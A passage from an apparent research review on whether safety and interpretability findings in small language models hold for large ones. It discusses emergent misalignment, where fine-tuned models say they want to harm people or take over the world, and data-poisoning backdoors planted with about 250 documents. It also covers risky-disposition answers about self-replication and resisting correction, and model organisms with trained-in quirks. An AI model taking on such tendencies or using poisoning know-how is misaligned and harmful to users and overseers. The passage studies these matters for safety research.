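| Relational | How the components work with others | The heads that steer and copy names in Pythia |
| Configurational | A geometric arrangement of parameters or internal states | Readable remainders in number embeddings |

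Trott tested two of these on heads that attend to the previous token, the kind that does the first step for an induction head. He used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds of each, and measured how much their heads attended to the previous token in ten English stories.

The heads appeared at nearly the same time in all the models, after about 1,000 training steps. A single curve over training time explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's attention. In larger models the attention rose slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached a higher peak. The heads' position was much less consistent. Among the 14-million-parameter models, the heads tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect it to match across models.

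Trott chose an easy case, reasoning that if mechanisms don't generalise between such similar models, they probably won't generalise further. He measured only what the heads attended to, not whether they affected the model's predictions. Yin and Steinhardt found that larger models depend much less on induction heads when learning from examples, even though these heads do the same job in small and large models. Trott's list includes functional matches like this one but doesn't cover how much a model depends on the heads, so importance would be a useful sixth type of match.

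### What toy models are good for

Work on tiny models does not prove anything about large ones, as Olsson and colleagues largely conceded when they separated their causal evidence from their correlations. Researchers usually defend it as a source of hypotheses to test on large models. A model with billions of parameters has too many possible mechanisms to search without some idea of what to look for. Kantamneni and Tegmark, for example, might never have fitted a helix if nobody had found circles in one-layer networks.

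A hypothesis from a small model can be useful even when it's wrong. Lieberum and colleagues might have expected, based on induction heads, that Chinchilla would attach each letter to the text of its answer, find the right text and copy the letter from there. They could rule this out because the heads attended to the letters themselves. This result also weakens the worry that researchers find only the mechanisms they already know. The worry is still reasonable, because two teams studied addition in GPT-J, one looking for a known algorithm and the other for simple rules in single neurons, and each found largely what it was looking for.

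How much small models can contribute also depends on how similar mechanisms are across models. Trott quotes an earlier essay by Chris Olah and colleagues, who imagined a kind of periodic table of features that recur across networks. If few features recur, they wrote, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year." The evidence so far falls between these two possibilities.

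The reply works only if someone runs the tests on large models, and these tests take a lot of compute. To save compute, Tigges and colleagues left the 6.9-billion- and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models out of their search for circuits. Yin and Steinhardt tested Olsson and colleagues' claim about induction heads in large models three years after it was made, and only on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

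## Misalignment, data poisoning and trends that reverse with size

A language model has tendencies as well as skills. Two models may both be able to write secure code, while only one inserts security flaws without telling the user. Safety researchers worry about such tendencies, and small models are the cheapest to test for them. But a small model that shows no sign of a bad tendency may lack that tendency, or may be too weak to show it.

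### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws. On unrelated questions, the model sometimes wrote that it wanted to harm people or take over the world, although its training examples contained nothing like that. A copy trained on secure code did not do this. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. Their best-known figure, 20% misaligned answers, comes from eight questions they picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026).

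Turner and colleagues (2025) soon reproduced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips about extreme sports, and found that training even the smallest possible adapter could cause the effect.

Schreiber and Goldstein came to a different conclusion. They trained 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, and trained copies on secure code for comparison. Each model then completed 240 sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The table shows how much lower each model scored after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, with two random seeds.

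| Model | Parameters | Drop, first seed | Drop, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | Not significant | Not significant |

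Only two open models were clearly misaligned with both seeds, and each has more than 200 billion parameters. Three models would count as affected with only one of the two seeds. With GPT-4o included, the correlation between size and the drop was 0.67. That figure depends heavily on the few largest models, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate.

The misalignment usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven cases where it appeared, stopping early kept at least 90% of the coding skill without a statistically significant drop in alignment, though a small drop could have gone unnoticed.

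### Why the training data matters

When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all of them became significantly less aligned, and the correlation with model size rose to 0.90. They also cite Chua and colleagues, who found that training on medical data made about 42% of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's answers misaligned, compared with 0% to 9% for the 8-billion-parameter version. The 32-billion-parameter model showed no misalignment after training on insecure code.

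There is no single model size at which emergent misalignment begins. Small models show it when the training data resembles the test questions, but the effect is then less surprising, because a model trained to give reckless medical advice will naturally do badly on questions about harm.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this idea in models with 14 billion to 32 billion parameters. Before the harmful training, they measured how close each model's internal response to a test prompt was to its average internal response to the training prompts. After training, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for models without the harmful training. They reported the strongest correlation across layers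 in each case, which slightly inflates the result.

Li and colleagues also rewrote the same bad content in a different format. A question about blood donation, for example, became a function to complete. Training on content written as code rather than advice cut the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average. This may be why Turner and colleagues succeeded with such small models, although Li and colleagues didn't test any model that small.

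Researchers also looked for a cause of misalignment inside these deliberately misaligned models. Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice shared nearly the same "misalignment direction" in their internal numbers, and that removing it reduced misalignment. Li and colleagues found the same for medical and financial advice in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, where the two directions had a similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). But the direction from a model trained on insecure code was almost unrelated to the medical one (−0.04), and removing it from the medical model made that model more misaligned. The shared direction therefore seems specific to models trained on bad advice.

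In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. About 40 good examples seemed to correct the misalignment, and the model then resisted the second round of bad advice. This resistance depended on the good answers being much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round made the model misaligned again. They also looked for the sudden turn in the adapter's parameters that Turner and colleagues had linked to the onset of misalignment. It appeared in the first round of training but not in the later ones, even though the model's behaviour changed in those too.

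These problems have little to do with model size, since the researchers found them without changing it. A claim that fails when the format or length of the training examples changes isn't ready to be tested on a larger model.

### A constant number of bad documents

An attacker can also create a bad tendency on purpose by planting documents in a model's training text, which is called data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the planted documents created a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise. The team trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using three seeds for each setting. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but didn't work reliably at any size with 100.

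Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. Larger models normally train on more text, so the same share amounts to more documents. The table compares the two assumptions at 20 training tokens per parameter. The last row is an extrapolation.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of the text | Documents needed for a constant 0.0035% |
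|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 5,400 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.00002% | About 42,000 |

If the success of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, large models are no harder to poison than small ones. They would probably be easier, because a larger collection of text gives an attacker more places to plant the same 250 documents. A researcher who measured only small models and reported the result as a percentage could conclude that large models are harder to poison, because the same percentage of a larger collection is more documents.

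A constant number of poisoned examples is plausible if larger models learn more from each one, which would make up for the dilution. The frequency threshold that Gu and colleagues found for invented biographies implies a similar result. If training text grows in proportion to model size, their exponent of 1.15 makes the number of examples needed proportional to 1/(number of parameters)^0.15. Going from 600 million to 13 billion parameters would then lower the number needed by only about a third. This agreement is only suggestive, because learning a fact differs from learning a backdoor.

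The number of poisoned documents needed is not exactly constant either. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by perplexity, which is roughly how many tokens the model is choosing between at each step. An increase of 50 already means the text is visibly damaged. In charts Anthropic published with the study, 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the 600-million-parameter model and by 400 or more in the other three. With 500 documents, the increases were similar at all four sizes. In fine-tuning experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data.

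The pretraining result covers a very simple behaviour in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, which earlier work had found harder to plant.

Later training can also change how an effect depends on model size. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), planted comments made models favour one of two named entities. At a fixed share of poisoned text, the effect was about as strong in large base models as in small ones. But after training to follow instructions, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

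The answer also depends on what counts as damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting ordinary clean text:

relative increase in perplexity ≈ C × (poisoned share)^a

Both C and a rose with model size. A higher C means more damage, but a higher a means the damage shrinks faster as the poisoned share falls. Suppose a small model has C = 1 and a = 0.5, and a large one has C = 2 and a = 1. At a poisoned share of 1%, perplexity rises by 10% in the small model and 2% in the large one. At 50%, it rises by 71% in the small model and 100% in the large one. Which model is more sensitive depends on the share, so a comparison at one share may not hold at another. C and a also changed during training.

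### When larger models do worse

Larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones on a task. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest whose results appeared in 2023, collected 11 tasks where this happened. Some required the model to ignore a distracting easier task or a misleading pattern. Others required it to depart from a text it had memorised.

Several of these trends reversed in larger models. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters on the same 11 tasks. On six tasks, scores followed a U-shaped curve, falling and then rising as model size increased. Scores kept falling up to the largest model on only four.

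One explanation for trends that reverse with size is that a model learns to detect a misleading clue before it learns to reject it. In a hypothetical test, each question has two options and a clue that points to the wrong one. A model that misses the clue guesses and is right half the time. A model that detects the clue answers wrongly unless it has also learned to reject it.

| Parameters | Notices the clue | Sees through it, if noticed | Correct answers |
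|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10% | 0% | 45% |
| 1 billion | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 10 billion | 90% | 20% | 23% |
| 100 billion | 100% | 80% | 80% |

Both skills improve with each increase in size, but the score falls until the second skill catches up. Someone who tested only the first three models would predict that the fourth would do very badly. More runs at those three sizes would help rule out unlucky seeds as the cause of the drop, but they would also make the wrong prediction look more certain.

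The trend in emergent misalignment may also reverse with size. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study of models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, which they read as showing that larger models were slightly less misaligned. That trend was not statistically significant, and rates of misalignment were low throughout. Among the models they tested themselves, which covered a wider range of sizes, larger models were more misaligned.

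*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) found reversals on ordinary benchmarks. It tested 31 models, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters outperformed those with at least 70 billion by an average of 28.4 percentage points. The larger models did better on 48.1% of the problems.

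Hakim traced the reversal to over-long answers. On these 115 problems, the large models wrote 202 tokens on average and the small ones 127. To test whether length was the cause, Hakim asked three small and four larger models to answer in under 50 words for maths and under 10 for reading comprehension. The larger models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell from 84.4% to 81.3%. On the school maths problems, the small models had led by 13.1 points, but with brief answers the larger ones led by 7.7. The lead also reversed on science questions from MMLU. On BoolQ, where the model has to combine information from a passage, brief answers didn't narrow the gap.

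If this is right, the larger models had the ability but a habit kept them from using it. The size of the effect is probably exaggerated, though. Hakim chose the 115 problems because large models had done badly on them, so some of the gap must be due to chance, and a second attempt with a different prompt would tend to score better even if the prompt made no difference. The experiment also left out the other 1,370 problems, where short answers might do more harm than good. Two of the four "large" models tested have 32 billion and 67 billion parameters, below the study's own cutoff of 70 billion.

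### Gaps that close, persist or widen

Even when larger models are better at everything, they may improve faster at some things than at others. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, measure this by dividing the error on one kind of text by the error on a baseline:

ratio of errors = γ × compute^Δ

Here γ sets the initial gap, and Δ is the baseline's rate of improvement minus the other's. As compute grows, the gap closes if Δ is negative and widens if it is positive. For example, if ten times the compute cuts the baseline's error by 20% and the other error by 15%, both improve, but the ratio of the other error to the baseline's is multiplied by 0.85/0.80, an increase of about 6%.

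Held and colleagues trained 255 models, 85 on each of three collections of text, using 10^18 to 10^20 operations per model. 10^20 operations are enough to train a model with about 900 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter.

The gaps between academic subjects mostly closed as models grew. On a collection of openly licensed text, the loss on humanities questions started 29% higher than the loss on science and maths questions and ended within 5% of it. On one collection of web text, it was still 12% higher at the end. A tiny model's weakness in law or philosophy is therefore a poor predictor of a large model's.

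As models were trained with more compute, their performance on Canadian English caught up slightly with their performance on US English. Singaporean English stayed about as far behind, while Sri Lankan and Nigerian English fell further behind, by 0.3% to 0.9% for each tenfold increase in compute. On the openly licensed text, models were at first slightly worse at Singaporean than at Nigerian English, but the order reversed at about 6 × 10^19 operations. Someone who wanted to help the worst-served group would have chosen the wrong group if they had tested only smaller models.

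Among ten varieties of English, those with more English speakers online improved faster, with a correlation of at least 0.82. In separate tests, increasing model size changed the relative gaps between varieties, while adding training text improved all of them about equally. This fits the idea that larger models have room for rarer patterns, but the rarest varieties gained least from size, when one might expect them to gain most. Perhaps the models were still too small to learn the patterns of these varieties.

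In the third comparison, Held and colleagues used 154 sets of questions to measure how much probability the models gave to answers that agreed with a risky behaviour. Answers in favour of self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication became more likely with more compute, but answers in favour of scheming or resisting correction mostly did not, with their probability changing by between −0.39 and +0.02 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute.

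This is weak evidence that large models won't scheme. The models were small and had no training as assistants, and agreeing with a written statement is not the same as acting on it. A model that can't yet plan a deception would show the same flat line even if it would be inclined to deceive once it could.

### Altered models depend on how they were made

Researchers often can't wait for a bad tendency to appear naturally, so they train it into a model, called a model organism, and test whether their tools can find it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Model Organism Lottery* whether the result depends on how researchers made the model.

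The researchers built 61 models with about 1 billion parameters each from two open models, OLMo2 and Gemma 3. Each had one of three harmless quirks: stating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military discussions. The researchers used seven methods to train in each quirk, including training on example conversations, invented documents, and pairs of better and worse answers. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tested whether four tools for reading a model's internal states could recover the quirk.

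Models that behaved alike differed greatly in how easy they were to interpret, and which training method made this easiest varied with the quirk, the tool and the starting model. Quirks mixed into OLMo's original training, rather than added afterwards, were usually among the hardest to find. Mixing them in is probably closer to how a real model acquires unwanted behaviour.

They also trained 96 models to imitate the first ones. With one of the tools, a language model that answers questions about another model's internal states, the quirk was identified 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% of the time in the imitators. The differences between methods don't seem to be due to chance, because shuffling the training data changed the results very little, although the team tried this only with the cake quirk.

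If a tool works on an altered 1-billion-parameter model and fails on an altered 70-billion-parameter one, the cause could be size or the way the researchers trained in the behaviour. An altered model can show the behaviour under study without having acquired it the way an unaltered model would. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models made in several ways. They also say their models are probably too small for more sophisticated behaviour, so someone should repeat the study with larger models and real safety problems.

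Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, suggest that some altered models are simply damaged. They re-examined 19 of the OLMo models, including two that each showed the cake quirk 71% of the time. In ordinary conversation, one of the two replied normally and the other kept repeating itself. A tool that translates internal states directly into words worked better on the less damaged models, with a rank correlation of 0.76 between its success and the models' general knowledge. This is compatible with the finding that more realistic training makes quirks harder to read, because the 0.76 is for one tool, and an undamaged model can still have a quirk that another tool misses.

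They recommend checking an altered model's knowledge, conversation and style against the original's, and averaging the two models' parameters. Averaging weakens the quirk somewhat but repairs some of the damage.

### Should companies have to release small versions?

Outside researchers usually can't inspect the largest commercial models. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a law to give them a substitute. Within one to three months of deploying a leading model, a company would have to publish a small version with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters. The company would train it on the same data with the same objectives, then train it further to imitate the large model. Anyone could download and study it.

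Upadhyay and colleagues, at the AI company Martian, argue that this would let many more people look for safety problems while companies keep their best models private. They put the cost of an 8-billion-parameter version at about $93,000, or 0.1% of the cost of a leading model. That seems too low if the small model sees the same data, because a model with 0.5% to 5% of the parameters would then take about 0.5% to 5% of the training compute. They argue that the company can reuse its data and infrastructure, but this doesn't reduce the compute needed. The cost would still be modest for these companies.

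Upadhyay and colleagues also consider the objections that a small model might reveal trade secrets, help people misuse the large one or take some of its customers. They reply that the size limit, the delay and a security check before release would reduce these risks, but admit that the rule might draw attention away from other safety policies.

The most serious objection is that safety findings may not carry over to the large model. As evidence that they do, the paper cites experiments in which researchers found an adjustment that suppressed a backdoor in a 0.5-billion-parameter model, then translated it for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. The backdoor's success rate fell from about 100% to under 5%. Another study carried similar adjustments from models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. The larger models in these studies were at most eight times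 the size of the smaller ones, while the proposed law would rely on findings holding across increases of 20 to 200 times. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that the research is young and that some behaviours may appear only in the largest models. They propose starting with voluntary releases and regular reviews.

A small version trained to imitate the large model should be a better proxy than an unrelated small model, because it learns directly from the large model's output. It would be useful for developing tools and finding problems that the two models share, but much less useful for showing that the large model is safe. A small version of Qwen3-235B, for instance, would have between 1.2 billion and 12 billion parameters. Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both seeds after training on insecure code, but none of the models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested in that range did.
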